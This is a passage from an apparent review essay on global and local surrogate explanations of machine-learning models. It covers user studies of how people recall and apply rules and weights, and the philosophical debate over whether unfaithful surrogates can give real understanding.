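In the test on BERT, LIME did not help people make edits that flipped the model's label, but the student's weights may have. Compared with no explanation, LIME changed the share of flipped labels by −4.4 points (interval −12.5 to +3.7), and the student's weights changed it by +7.3 points (−0.8 to +15.4). Neither change is statistically significant. With the word list added, the gain was 18.7 points (10.8 to 26.6), far too large to attribute to chance.

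The paper compares each explanation only with the control group, but its figures allow a rough comparison between the two surrogates. The gap between them is 11.7 points for flipped labels, with a margin of error of about 8, and 7.9 points for confidence, with a margin of about 6. The global surrogate was therefore probably better than the local one. But this is one of ten possible comparisons between the five BERT groups, and the result would be borderline after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

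LIME didn't help in training either, when the highlights were in view, so forgetting can't explain its poor result. LIME users followed the highlights more than users of the student's weights did, but gained less. When they first replaced a word, they chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the other group. Edits to the words LIME highlighted also reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to the words the student highlighted.

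The word list made more difference than the weights. It is an extremely short global surrogate that gives 40 words and the direction in which each one pushes the label. Workers kept using it in the test, when it was no longer on the screen. Words from the list made up 17.1% of insertions in training and 18.2% in the test, while their share of deletions fell only from 21.2% to 17.3%. The workers were at home and could have written the words down, so they may not have relied on memory, but this is the study's best evidence that people used something from a surrogate on new cases.

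### Why people could edit reviews but not predict them

The group with the word list had the best results in editing and among the worst in guessing. One reason is that editing requires less knowledge of the model. In a linear model, replacing a word of weight w with one of weight w′ changes the score by w′ − w, whatever the rest of the review contains. A person who knows a few strong words can therefore push the score in the right direction. To guess the label, they need the sign of the whole sum, which includes words whose weights they never learned.

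Suppose the words a person knows account for a share s of the variation in the model's score, and that the rest varies independently. If scores follow a bell curve centred on the boundary between the labels, someone who adds up the known weights perfectly will predict the label correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π.

For s = 10%, this is only 60%. Reaching 75% would require knowing words that account for half of the variation. Real participants also can't add up weights in their heads, so they would do worse.

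The test conditions favoured editing too. Workers could see the model's confidence after each change, so they could try a word from the list and undo the change if it didn't work. They made 7.5 edits per review on average. Even the BERT control group lowered the model's confidence by 9.2 points in this way. The editing score thus combines what people had learned with how well they searched, and an explanation could improve it just by suggesting where to start. A stricter test would allow one edit and show no confidence score.

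Pooling the guesses may also have hidden some learning. Workers always guessed before they saw the explanation for that review, so the researchers pooled the guesses from all 30 reviews, including the earliest ones. If explanations raised accuracy steadily from 57% at the start to 67% at the end, the average gain would be 5 points, which the experiment would often have missed because its margin of error was about 5 points. The interval for the student's weights runs from −2.0 to +8.8 points, so it includes gains large enough to be useful.

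Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks because they can show differences between explanations that guessing the model's output can't. That is a good reason to include them, but an editing score can't replace a prediction score, since a person may know how to shift a model's output without being able to predict it.

### Surrogates of agents

Since 2024, most new user studies of global surrogates seem to be about agents, which choose a series of actions in a game or simulation. An agent's policy maps each situation to an action, so researchers can imitate it with a decision tree, just as they can imitate a classifier.

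In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues fitted decision trees to agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. For each situation, a language model put the tree path that led to the agent's action into ordinary prose. Twenty-nine university students watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again.

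The prose explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4.0 compared with no explanation (p < .01), which would raise someone's accuracy from 50% to 80%. Participants did about as well with them as with explanations by a human expert.

The odds of a correct prediction were 18.1 times higher with the prose than with the same path written as a plain list of conditions. If both ratios come from the same statistical model, the list reduced the odds to about a fifth of those with no explanation (4.0/18.1 = 0.22). So the surrogate's actual rules may have misled people, and a summary of those rules may have helped them. The summary could mention a goal, such as finding unexplored rooms, which is easier to use than a series of conditions on rooms and rubble.

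This is a promising result for prediction, but it doesn't show transfer, because participants had the explanation in front of them when they made the second prediction. The agents also appear to have followed strategies that the researchers wrote by hand, which a tree can imitate more easily than it can imitate a trained network. Participants predicted far better with prose based on the tree than with prose based on samples of the agent's behaviour, but they showed no significant preference for it.

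*xSRL* (2024) reports a larger study, in which 270 people saw explanations of an agent's single decisions (local), its overall behaviour (global), or both. For unsafe agents, people answered 48.1% of questions correctly with local explanations and 60.4% with global ones, and adding local explanations to global ones made no difference. For safe agents, they answered 68.9% correctly with local explanations, 73.7% with global ones and 77.4% with both. At least one of the questions asked why an agent had acted, for example to reach its goal or to avoid a risk. The results therefore suggest that global explanations are better than local ones for understanding an agent's reasons, but they don't show whether people could predict its next action.

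The most recent study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), gave 50 people a tree that imitates a network trained to play Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw four game states and had to infer the action from the tree, which stayed on screen. The study returned to the older practice of scoring people against the surrogate, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output.

The tree's tests use 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the image, with names such as F7 and F13. In one example, a reader compares 6.81 with 0.81, then 0.00 with 1.97, then 11.71 with 20.08, and arrives at action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this without learning anything about the game or the agent. Transfer to a new screen is also practically impossible, because even a person who had memorised the whole tree would not know the value of F13 for that screen.

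Qian and colleagues also judge their surrogates mainly by how well they play, but the surrogate that plays best may not be the one that imitates the agent best. In a simulated moon landing, a tree chose the same action as one trained agent in 78.0% of situations, and a logistic regression did so in 73.0%. The tree scored 45.6% as much as the agent, and the logistic regression scored 198.4% as much. The logistic regression is clearly the better pilot, but scoring about twice as much as the agent means it behaves differently, so the tree is more useful to someone who wants to predict the agent.

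## What users remember of weights and rules

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people could read the surrogate on the screen. In a transfer test, they have to recall it and then apply it, so a low score can come from a failure at either step. Researchers can separate the two by testing the same people with and without the explanation on screen. A lower score without it suggests that they had trouble recalling it.

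### Two weights against eight

Even an exact explanation can be too long to apply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 1,250 online workers for an experiment with linear models that estimate the price of apartments in New York. The shorter model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

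The shorter model gives $1,015,000 for a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet. The longer model kept the same numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the distance to the subway.

Some workers saw the weights of one of the models, and others saw only its features and the prices it predicted. A fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, they had to predict the model's price for new ones. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so the groups differed only in how much of the model they could see. The weights stayed on screen throughout, so the workers who saw them didn't have to memorise them.

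Workers who saw two weights made the smallest errors in predicting the model, and workers who saw eight made the largest (p < .001 for each against the other groups). The published test statistics imply that seeing two weights improved predictions by roughly 0.8 standard deviations over seeing none. They also imply that people predicted the eight-weight model worse, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, when they could see its weights than when they could not. A repeat with 750 new workers and prices cut to a tenth gave similar differences.

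The researchers suspect information overload. A worker without weights can compare a new apartment with the practice ones, but one who tries to use eight weights has to do eight multiplications and add the results. Length may not be the only cause, because the longer model also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which the researchers think may have confused people.

The weights helped workers predict the model in cases where common sense gave the wrong answer. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the shorter model gives about $1.5 million, because it counts every bathroom in full. Workers without weights tended to predict a lower figure, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. But workers with weights also stayed closer to the model's inflated price when they estimated for themselves what the apartment was worth.

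Weak evidence also suggests that people memorised the two weights. In a pilot for a later experiment, workers estimated what each apartment had sold for before they saw the model's price. Those who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than other workers did (p < .001). This evidence is indirect because the researchers had not yet asked them to predict the model. Two round numbers are also among the easiest explanations to remember.

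### Hiding a tree and hiding a list of weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested memory directly, using inexact surrogates. They trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. They then fitted a decision tree and a linear model to each network as global surrogates. The 340 online participants saw rules (from the tree), weights (from the linear model), or a mixture of both. The researchers called the two labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants would not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

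Each participant predicted the network's label for 40 cases, some with the explanation on screen and some without. The display of weights left out the products and their total, so participants had to calculate them. After each case, they learned the network's answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the surrogate matched the network on 90% of them and the network gave each label equally often. Guessing would therefore score 50%, and applying the surrogate perfectly would score 90%.

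| | Explanation on screen | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | no significant difference |
| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine, weights | no significant difference | 72.3% |

Without the tree, participants in the rules group lost 15 points on mushrooms and 11 on wine. The weights and mixture groups showed no detectable loss. On wine, the weights group did better than the rules group when both worked from memory (p < .005). On mushrooms, the rules group did better when the explanations were visible (p < .0001).

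Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people internalise weights more easily. The wine results support this well. The mushroom results are weaker evidence, because participants scored only 65.6% while they could see the weights and so had little accuracy to lose. The researchers point out that the mushroom data are less linear and that the mushroom tree had two fewer final labels, both of which favour rules.

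Explanation length made no significant difference here. Half of the design used two-level trees or three weights, and the other half used three-level trees or six weights. Participants only had to choose between two labels, which they could often do while ignoring the smaller weights, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the apartment study.

The experiment compares two forms of explanation and can't show that either is better than none, because every group saw explanations. By the last case, participants had seen the network's answers to 39 others. Someone could learn a good deal about six features from those answers alone, and perhaps reach 63.9% or even 72.3%. A control group with the same cases and feedback but no explanations would have shown whether the explanations helped.

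The instructions may also have favoured weights. The tutorial on weights suggested a shortcut, looking for features with large contributions and unusually high or low values. The tutorial on rules told people not to copy down the tree because they would see it again, which gave them little reason to memorise it. The explanations kept reappearing, so participants only had to remember them for minutes. The researchers also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly half of everyone who tried, so the results apply to people who can already read such explanations correctly.

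### How people work out a prediction

In an earlier study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they used both forms. A made-up wine helps to show what the students did. It has 11% alcohol, 0.4 grams per litre of acetic acid and 0.7 of sulphates, and the surrogate is

total = alcohol − 5 × acetic acid + 4 × sulphates − 11,

where a positive total means Type 2. The exact total is 11 − 2 + 2.8 − 11 = 0.8.

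Some students did rough sums. For this wine, they would notice that the alcohol and the constant cancel out and that sulphates add slightly more than the acid takes away. They would then answer "Type 2" without finishing the calculation. They also ignored features whose contributions were usually small. Rough sums became difficult when the total was close to zero, because a small error could change the answer.

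Others avoided arithmetic and remembered only that alcohol and sulphates count towards Type 2 and that acid counts against it. A bar beside each value on the screen showed whether it was high or low compared with other wines. If the bars for alcohol and sulphates were long and the bar for acid was short, they answered "Type 2". As they saw the network's answers, they adjusted their sense of how much each feature mattered.

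Students using a tree followed its branches. For example, a tree might test whether a wine's alcohol is above 10.5%, then whether its acid is below 0.6, and label a wine that passes both "Type 2". To follow the tree from memory, a student has to recall the first feature and its threshold, choose a branch, and recall the next test on that branch, continuing until they reach a label. One student used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72, and another sometimes couldn't remember which feature came next.

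### Why a tree is harder to recall

The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation. Its memory equation comes from ACT-R, a long-established psychological theory of how people store and retrieve facts. Each fact i, such as "the weight of alcohol is 1", has an activation

Aᵢ = ln( Σⱼ Δtᵢⱼ^(−0.5) ) − mᵢ + ε.

The sum runs over every past use of the fact, and Δtᵢⱼ is the time since use j. The number mᵢ counts the ways the fact fails to match what the person is trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The person retrieves the fact with the highest activation if that activation exceeds a threshold κ, which differs from person to person. If no fact exceeds it, the person recalls nothing.

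Without the noise and mismatch terms, a fact used once, 25 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.2), or about −1.6. After 100 seconds, this falls to ln(0.1), or about −2.3. If the person used the fact both 100 and 25 seconds ago, its activation is ln(0.3), or about −1.2. Frequent and recent use therefore keeps a fact available. The mismatch term accounts for mix-ups. If a tree tests acid in two places, the two thresholds are similar facts, and noise can make the person recall the wrong one.

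In CoXAM, each feature's weight is one fact to remember. Each test in a tree takes four: the feature, the threshold and where each of the two branches leads. Each endpoint takes one, its label. A full tree with three levels has seven tests and eight endpoints, so it takes 7 × 4 + 8 = 36 facts, compared with seven for six weights and a constant.

People also get less practice with most of a tree's tests than with weights. Someone who adds up all six weights uses each one on every case, but someone following the tree uses only three of its seven tests per case. If cases split evenly, each of the four tests at the bottom comes up in one case out of four.

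Errors in recalling a tree also carry forward. To follow one path through three levels, a person must recall three features, three thresholds, three branches and a label, which is ten facts. If they recall each with 95% reliability, they complete the path about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If they forget one of six weights in a linear model, the total is less accurate, but its sign may still be right.

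The strategy of judging by signs and sizes needs even less memory. In CoXAM, it starts with a vague weight of +1 or −1 for each feature, copied from the sign in the explanation, and revises these weights after each answer from the network. If people do this, the weights group may have performed steadily without remembering the weights, by taking six plus and minus signs from the explanation and learning the rest from feedback.

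CoXAM chooses among strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time,

where γ is how much the person minds spending another second. The researchers fitted γ, the memory threshold κ and a third setting to each participant's answers. The simulated users then reached the following accuracies.

| Simulated strategy | Mushrooms, on screen | Mushrooms, hidden | Wine, on screen | Wine, hidden |
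|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following branches | 74.6% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| Rough sums | 64.6% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Signs and sizes | 49.4% | 56.1% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

Rough sums were no better than guessing on wine, where the larger values make mental arithmetic harder. The people who did well with weights on wine may therefore have ignored the exact numbers.

These results describe software, and nobody recorded which strategies the 340 participants used. Across the 12 combinations of data set, explanation and visibility, CoXAM's average accuracy was typically within 2 points of the human average. But its settings were fitted to those same participants' answers, which explains much of the agreement. A better test would be to fit CoXAM to one group and predict the results of another.

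### Changing the output from memory

After the 40 predictions, participants saw 40 more cases and had to alter one feature in each just enough to change the network's label. On wine, the weights group succeeded 43.6% of the time and the rules group 26.8% (p < .001). On mushrooms, the groups did not differ significantly. Unlike the workers who edited hotel reviews, these participants received no feedback on their edits.

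In the think-aloud study, students with the weights on screen could calculate an edit that would change the label. The made-up wine has a total of 0.8 and alcohol has a weight of 1, so lowering alcohol by slightly more than 0.8, to about 10.1%, makes the total negative. None of the students could do this from memory. They picked a feature they remembered as influential and changed its value until a different label seemed likely.

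Students with a tree moved a feature across a threshold, usually the one at the top of the tree or the last one before the label. The top threshold was easy to remember because it applied to every case. With either form of explanation, some students repeated an edit from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the rules group's edits to this habit, which had the lowest success rate of any strategy.

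The rules group seems to have done poorly on wine because the tree's precise threshold encouraged edits that were too small, not because of forgetting. In the made-up example, a person who follows the tree would lower alcohol to 10.4%, just below the threshold of 10.5%. The weighted total would still be 0.2, so the edit fails if the network's own boundary is closer to the one the weights imply. Participants in the rules group did make smaller changes than the others. When CoXAM crossed a threshold with the wine tree in view, its edits changed the tree's label 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2%. Simulated users did better when they overshot the threshold.

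### Base weights with adjustments

A surrogate could be more accurate without becoming much harder to remember if it reused what people had already learned. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tried this in *Incremental XAI* on a random forest that predicts house prices in King County, Washington, from number of bathrooms, living area, building grade and age.

Their program first looks for the best place to divide the houses into two groups, which turned out to be a living area of 2,500 square feet. Smaller houses, the majority, get a base set of weights w. Larger houses get the same weights plus adjustments Δw:

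smaller houses: g(x) = Σ wᵣxᵣ
larger houses: g(x) = Σ (wᵣ + Δwᵣ)xᵣ.

The sums include a constant. The program chooses both sets of weights together to minimise

Σ (g(x) − f(x))² + λ Σ |Δwᵣ|,

where the first sum runs over the houses and the second over the adjustments. The second term charges for every adjustment, so the program sets an adjustment to zero unless it improves the fit enough. For example, each 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house. For a larger house, the adjustment is another $120,000, which makes $215,000.

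Bo and colleagues compared this incremental surrogate with a single global surrogate, LIME, and a "subglobal" surrogate with two unrelated sets of weights, one for each group of houses.

| Surrogate | Weights to learn, besides constants | Average difference from the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 4 | $68,400 |
| Incremental | 4, plus up to 4 adjustments | $53,800 |
| Subglobal | 8 | $48,500 |
| Local (LIME) | 4 new ones for every house | $32,400 |

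LIME, the local surrogate, was the most accurate, but some of its weights would mislead anyone who applied them to other houses. For one 1,500-square-foot house, each extra 1,000 square feet lowered LIME's predicted price by $18,000.

The 160 online participants each worked with one kind of surrogate. For each of 30 houses, they first predicted the forest's price without an explanation. They then saw the explanation, including the surrogate's own price, and predicted again before learning the forest's price. For the first prediction, they could type in the weights they remembered and have the software calculate the sum, so they didn't need to do mental arithmetic.

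| Average error in predicting the forest | Explanation hidden | Explanation on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $270,100 | $145,100 |
| Other three surrogates | $172,600 | $66,000 |

The global group did worst both with and without the explanation (p < .0001). In the other groups, hiding the explanation more than doubled the average error, whereas hiding the weights in the wine experiment had made no detectable difference. This may be because people in the house study could copy the surrogate's price while the explanation was on screen, whereas the wine display left out the total. Another possible reason is that predicting a price requires fairly accurate weights, while choosing between two labels may require only their signs.

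Without the explanation, the local group did about as well overall as the incremental and subglobal groups. This is surprising because the local group's weights changed with every house. The group may have learned mainly from the prices the forest predicted, which everyone saw after each case. If so, the global group's larger errors may mean that studying an inaccurate surrogate made people worse at predicting the forest than feedback alone would have. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no group without explanations.

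On larger houses, the local group's errors without the explanation were reported to be about $104,600 greater than those of the incremental and subglobal groups. The exact gap is uncertain because the published averages, $104,600 and $292,800, differ by $188,200. One average is identical to the reported gap, probably because of a copying error.

The adjustments helped memory less than the researchers had hoped. The incremental group predicted the forest no better than the subglobal group, so the advantage over a single global surrogate seems to come from dividing the houses in two. When participants had to write down the weights at the end, their recall of most weights did not differ significantly between kinds of surrogate. The incremental group did recall the constant more accurately than the global and local groups, by about $456,000, but not significantly better than the subglobal group.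 Without the explanation, the incremental and global groups took about 47 seconds to make a prediction, while the subglobal and local groups took 56 seconds.

These participants were an even more select group than those in the wine and mushroom study, because 336 other people failed the screening questions. They found all four kinds of explanation about equally helpful, although the global group's errors were far larger than the other groups'.

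## When the surrogate and the model disagree

In the house-price study, the people who worked with the least accurate surrogate also made the largest errors in predicting the forest's outputs. People who rely on a surrogate repeat its mistakes and add their own. How much accuracy they lose depends on how often they and the surrogate are wrong, and on whether they are wrong in the same cases.

### How the user's errors combine with the surrogate's

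Take a black-box model f with two possible outputs. Let φ be the fidelity of the surrogate g, and let q be the share of cases in which the user applies g correctly. If the user's mistakes are independent of the surrogate's, the formula used for the depression rules applies, with q for r and a second term for mistakes that cancel out:

expected accuracy = qφ + (1 − q)(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A user who applied the same surrogate perfectly would score 0.9, the highest score possible when the user's mistakes are independent of the surrogate's. In the wine and mushroom experiment, where φ was 0.9, the rules group scored 78.7% on mushrooms, which would correspond to a q of about 0.86.

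The formula can also be written as

2 × accuracy − 1 = (2q − 1)(2φ − 1).

Each factor runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, so a weakness in either one limits the result. Suppose a large tree has a fidelity of 95%, but people apply it correctly only 70% of the time. They will predict f correctly in 68% of cases. They will do better with a smaller tree that has a fidelity of only 85% but that they apply correctly 90% of the time, because they will then predict f correctly in 78% of cases.

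A surrogate can also make someone worse at predicting f. Hase and Bansal's students predicted about 70% of outputs correctly before they saw any explanation. If such a student relies only on a surrogate, and correctly predicts the surrogate's output 80% of the time (q = 0.8), they will improve only if the surrogate's fidelity is above 83%.

### When the mistakes are not independent

People know things about loans and illnesses that the surrogate leaves out, so their departures from it aren't random. Let c be the share of cases in which the user departs from g and g is also wrong. Without assuming independence,

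expected accuracy = q + φ − 1 + 2c.

With q = 0.8 and φ = 0.9, accuracy can be anywhere from 70% (c = 0) to 90% (c = 0.1). If the user's departures from the surrogate are independent of its mistakes, c = 0.02. A user with q = 0.9 who departs from the surrogate exactly where it is wrong would predict f perfectly. Someone with another source of knowledge about f can therefore predict it more accurately than the surrogate does. But accuracy exceeds φ only if more than half of the user's departures fall on the surrogate's mistakes, and people rarely know where those are.

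The second term of the formula also shrinks when there are more than two outputs, because two mistakes no longer always match. With five outputs and evenly spread mistakes, they match a quarter of the time, and the 74% in the example falls to 72.5%.

The most serious problem is that a surrogate with high average fidelity can still often disagree with the model in the cases people care about. Suppose a fifth of loan applicants are close to the cut-off, and a surrogate matches the model for 60% of them and 97.5% of the others. Its overall fidelity is 90%, but a user with q = 0.8 will predict the model correctly for only 56% of the borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask what a small change would do.

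A surrogate's errors can also cluster in one group of people. Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant from a minority that makes up 8% of applicants, and judges everyone else by income alone. A surrogate that uses only income matches the model for the other 92% and for minority applicants whose income is too low anyway. If those are half of the minority, the surrogate's fidelity is 96%. It is wrong about the remaining 4%, whom the model rejects only because they belong to the minority. Someone who studied this surrogate would predict the model very well on average but would believe that the model didn't discriminate.

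### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

The formula assumes that the surrogate implies an answer to the user's question, but people may also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this separately from poor fidelity in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by using models simple enough to explain exactly. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on diabetes data with seven features, then showed explanations of one of the two models to 200 online participants, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

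Each participant saw four explanations, which the researchers presented as coming from models for four different diseases:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a decision surface, which maps how the output for one person changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, which gives a change that would have moved one person from high risk to low
- the whole model, as a tree or as an equation with its weights

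With each explanation still on screen, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement was about information in the explanation. The other was about something the explanation did not show, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows that a feature matters but not in which direction, so nobody can tell from it whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

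| Explanation | Correct about what it contained | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the published regression coefficients. Guessing would give 33%, so people did worse than that with three of the four explanations when they had to recognise what they couldn't know.

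Part of the reason is that participants seldom chose "cannot infer". On average, they chose it for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Combined with the table, this means that they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was correct and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could hardly tell the two kinds of statement apart.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people most often misread the explanations they find easy to understand. The evidence for this is mixed. People were significantly better at recognising the limits of counterfactuals than those of the other explanations. But in the regression, their scores on this measure did not differ significantly between the whole model, which they found hard to understand, and the bar chart or decision surface, which they found easy. It is safer to conclude that understanding what an explanation contains does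 little to stop people reading too much into it. Participants who scored higher on statements about an explanation's contents did not score significantly differently on statements about its limits (p = .10).

For the bar chart and the whole model, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" about missing information were significantly more confident than those who answered "cannot infer". Some of this difference may come from the wording, since people who feel unsure would tend to choose "cannot infer".

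An unsupported conclusion can still be correct. Someone who concludes from the bar chart that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk is probably using medical common sense, and the model may well behave that way. The experiment measured whether people know the limits of an explanation, not how many wrong predictions they make by ignoring them. The danger is greater with a fitted surrogate, because people can be wrong about what it shows as well as what it leaves open.

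### Trust in unfaithful explanations

If people noticed that a surrogate was unfaithful, they could rely on it less. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment with nine combinations of model accuracy and explanation fidelity. For a system of medium accuracy (0.76), low-fidelity explanations reduced trust, while high-fidelity ones did not. These very short explanations could lower trust but didn't raise it, and the model's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. The paper suggests that people feel deceived when an explanation conflicts with their own idea of how the system works.

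That reaction protects only people who can see the conflict. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a method for generating explanations that agree closely with a model's outputs while concealing its biases. When they tested these explanations on domain experts, the explanations misled the experts into trusting a problematic model. The income-only surrogate in the lending example would mislead users in the same way, because it matches nearly every decision they are likely to check and its reasoning looks fair.

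The two results are compatible. Low fidelity may reduce trust when users run into cases that contradict the explanation, whereas they see few such cases when a surrogate has high fidelity but uses the wrong features. A developer who reports only fidelity will miss this kind of failure too.

Both experiments measured trust, which doesn't show whether people could predict the models. Baer and colleagues did measure prediction. Accurate heat maps helped people do better than guessing, but nearly four-fifths of that advantage disappeared when the maps were partly wrong. This is direct evidence that an explanation can lose most of its benefit when part of it is wrong, although heat maps aren't surrogates.

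### The case against unfaithful explanations

Rudin objects to surrogates in principle, because explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" (quoted in Sullivan 2024, *SIDEs*). Any surrogate that people use alongside a black box differs from it somewhere, since a perfect one would replace it. The user usually can't tell where, as in the example of x₁·x₂. A doctor whose surrogate agrees with the model nine times in ten doesn't know whether it agrees for the current patient. Even when the outputs match, the surrogate may use different features, so a correct prediction can come with a false reason.

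Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a closely related argument the rationalization objection. He also finds it in an article by Babic and colleagues (2021), who describe such explanations as "fool's gold" that leaves people with "ersatz understanding". His version has three premises:

1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the black-box model.
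2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful to the model.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

If all three premises are true, surrogates don't provide significant understanding. Fleisher makes this conclusion weaker than the critics' because a weaker claim is harder to refute. Under the weaker version, people may gain some real understanding, but too little to be useful. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

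Even if this argument failed, Rudin's recommendation to use readable models would still stand. Fleisher agrees that there is a strong reason to follow it wherever such a model is about as accurate as a black box. They disagree about what to do when the readable model is less accurate, and about how often that happens.

### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher rejects the third premise because science often gains understanding from models that misrepresent their subject. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they didn't interact, but students who learn it still come to understand why a gas behaves as it does. A model of vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still explains why a bat shares blood with a hungry neighbour. Sharing pays off in the long run when others return the favour. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations.

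He argues that LIME's distortions have the same three benefits. They simplify the model, since a person can work through a short linear formula but not a neural network. They show what doesn't matter by setting its weight to zero, as the gas law does with the interaction between molecules. And they direct attention to the pattern the user needs. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would change the decision, so a surrogate that is accurate only for small changes may be right for them.

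The comparison is weakest on the question of when each simplification holds. As Fleisher himself notes, scientists understand well the conditions under which the gas law holds. Someone who sees a list of LIME's weights doesn't know when those weights hold. Flagging also works only if the audience recognises a zero as a deliberate simplification. A physicist knows that molecules interact, but a loan applicant who sees a zero beside "postcode" may reasonably think that the lender ignores postcodes. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study drew conclusions that even exact explanations didn't support, which makes such a misreading more plausible.

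A deceptive surrogate can also have all three benefits. The income-only surrogate is simple, gives minority membership zero weight, and concentrates on one pattern that is real for most applicants. Fleisher treats the benefits as fallible signs and also requires a model to fit the evidence, but this surrogate fits it well, with 96% fidelity. He could still reject it on moral grounds, because he holds that the reasons given to a rejected applicant must be true. This requires fidelity to the reasons for a decision, which a high rate of matching outputs doesn't establish.

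He concedes that current methods may seldom produce good idealisations. LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most, and other researchers have built models that fool them. He claims that nothing in principle prevents surrogates from giving understanding, and his argument is strong enough to support that.

### Separating idealisation from deception

Sullivan accepts that a false model can be useful and asks how to tell which ones are. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. Both are false, but only the Dutch model distorted something that mattered for its purpose. To save computation, the health institute that built it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The institute later dropped this simplification because it shifted blame from motorways to farms.

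Her framework asks researchers to state the purpose of an explanation, choose and justify a type of idealisation, turn its standards into rules they can test, and check what users make of the result. For idealisations that are supposed to keep only what makes a difference to the output, she considers three rules. In the notation used here, they are:

- **Map:** g(x) = f(x) for every case x.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the output of f unchanged.
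- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Map requires 100% fidelity, which surrogates of complex models almost never reach. With a threshold t, it becomes the usual fidelity test, which the income-only surrogate would pass at t = 0.95. Elimination detects the deception that this test misses, because removing minority membership from the lender's model would change the output for the 4% of applicants it rejects on that ground.

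The rule is hard to apply because most models can't run with a feature missing. A researcher has to substitute some value, and the result may depend on which one. Sullivan knew of no existing experiment that tests elimination. She still thinks LIME and SHAP probably fail it, because researchers have built models for which these methods miss the most important feature.

Even when an explanation passes these tests, Sullivan counts it as successful only if users recognise its limited scope, and she wants researchers to check this in user studies. Users also have to understand the explanation's purpose. Advice on how to reverse a decision can reasonably leave out an applicant's gender, because the applicant can't act on it. But if gender was the main reason for the decision, presenting that advice as an explanation would mislead the applicant.

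She suggests combining several explanations so that one can make up for the faults of another. She points out that this may suit engineers better than ordinary users, who can already have too much to take in.

### Toy surrogates of a whole model

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends surrogates without calling them idealisations. He discusses very simple global surrogates, such as small decision trees, and compares them to the toy models that scientists use for teaching and exploration.

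Toy surrogates differ from two kinds of idealisation that scientists use. Scientists use the first kind only until they have better mathematics or faster computers, but adding all the detail back to a toy surrogate would turn it into the black box it was supposed to explain. The second kind keeps the true causes of an event and drops the rest. Toy surrogates don't do this, since many different ones can imitate the same model equally well while using different features. For example, the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a single forest often had different tests at the same point.

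Páez therefore values a toy surrogate for what people can do with it. Like Speith and colleagues, he treats understanding as an ability, in this case the ability to use a model and to answer questions about what it would do if things were different. He requires that a toy surrogate approximate the model reasonably well and that researchers test in user studies whether people can interpret it.

He also argues that people need some understanding of the whole model before a local explanation can help them. Someone who learns that one applicant would have got a loan with a higher income can't tell whether the same is true of other applicants. A tree gives them rules for other cases, because each branch covers a different set of circumstances.

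His main example, the diabetes study by Bastani and colleagues, doesn't fully meet his own standard. He holds that understanding the forest requires correct answers about the forest, but the study scored students' answers against the tree extracted from it.

Another of his examples supports Rudin's position as much as his own. A checklist with two features, a defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, led to decisions about as good as those of random forests trained on 64 features. If that result holds, courts could use the checklist instead of the forest. The result also doesn't show that the checklist gives the same outputs as the forest, because two models that are each right in 80% of cases may agree in as few as 60%.

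### What each view predicts

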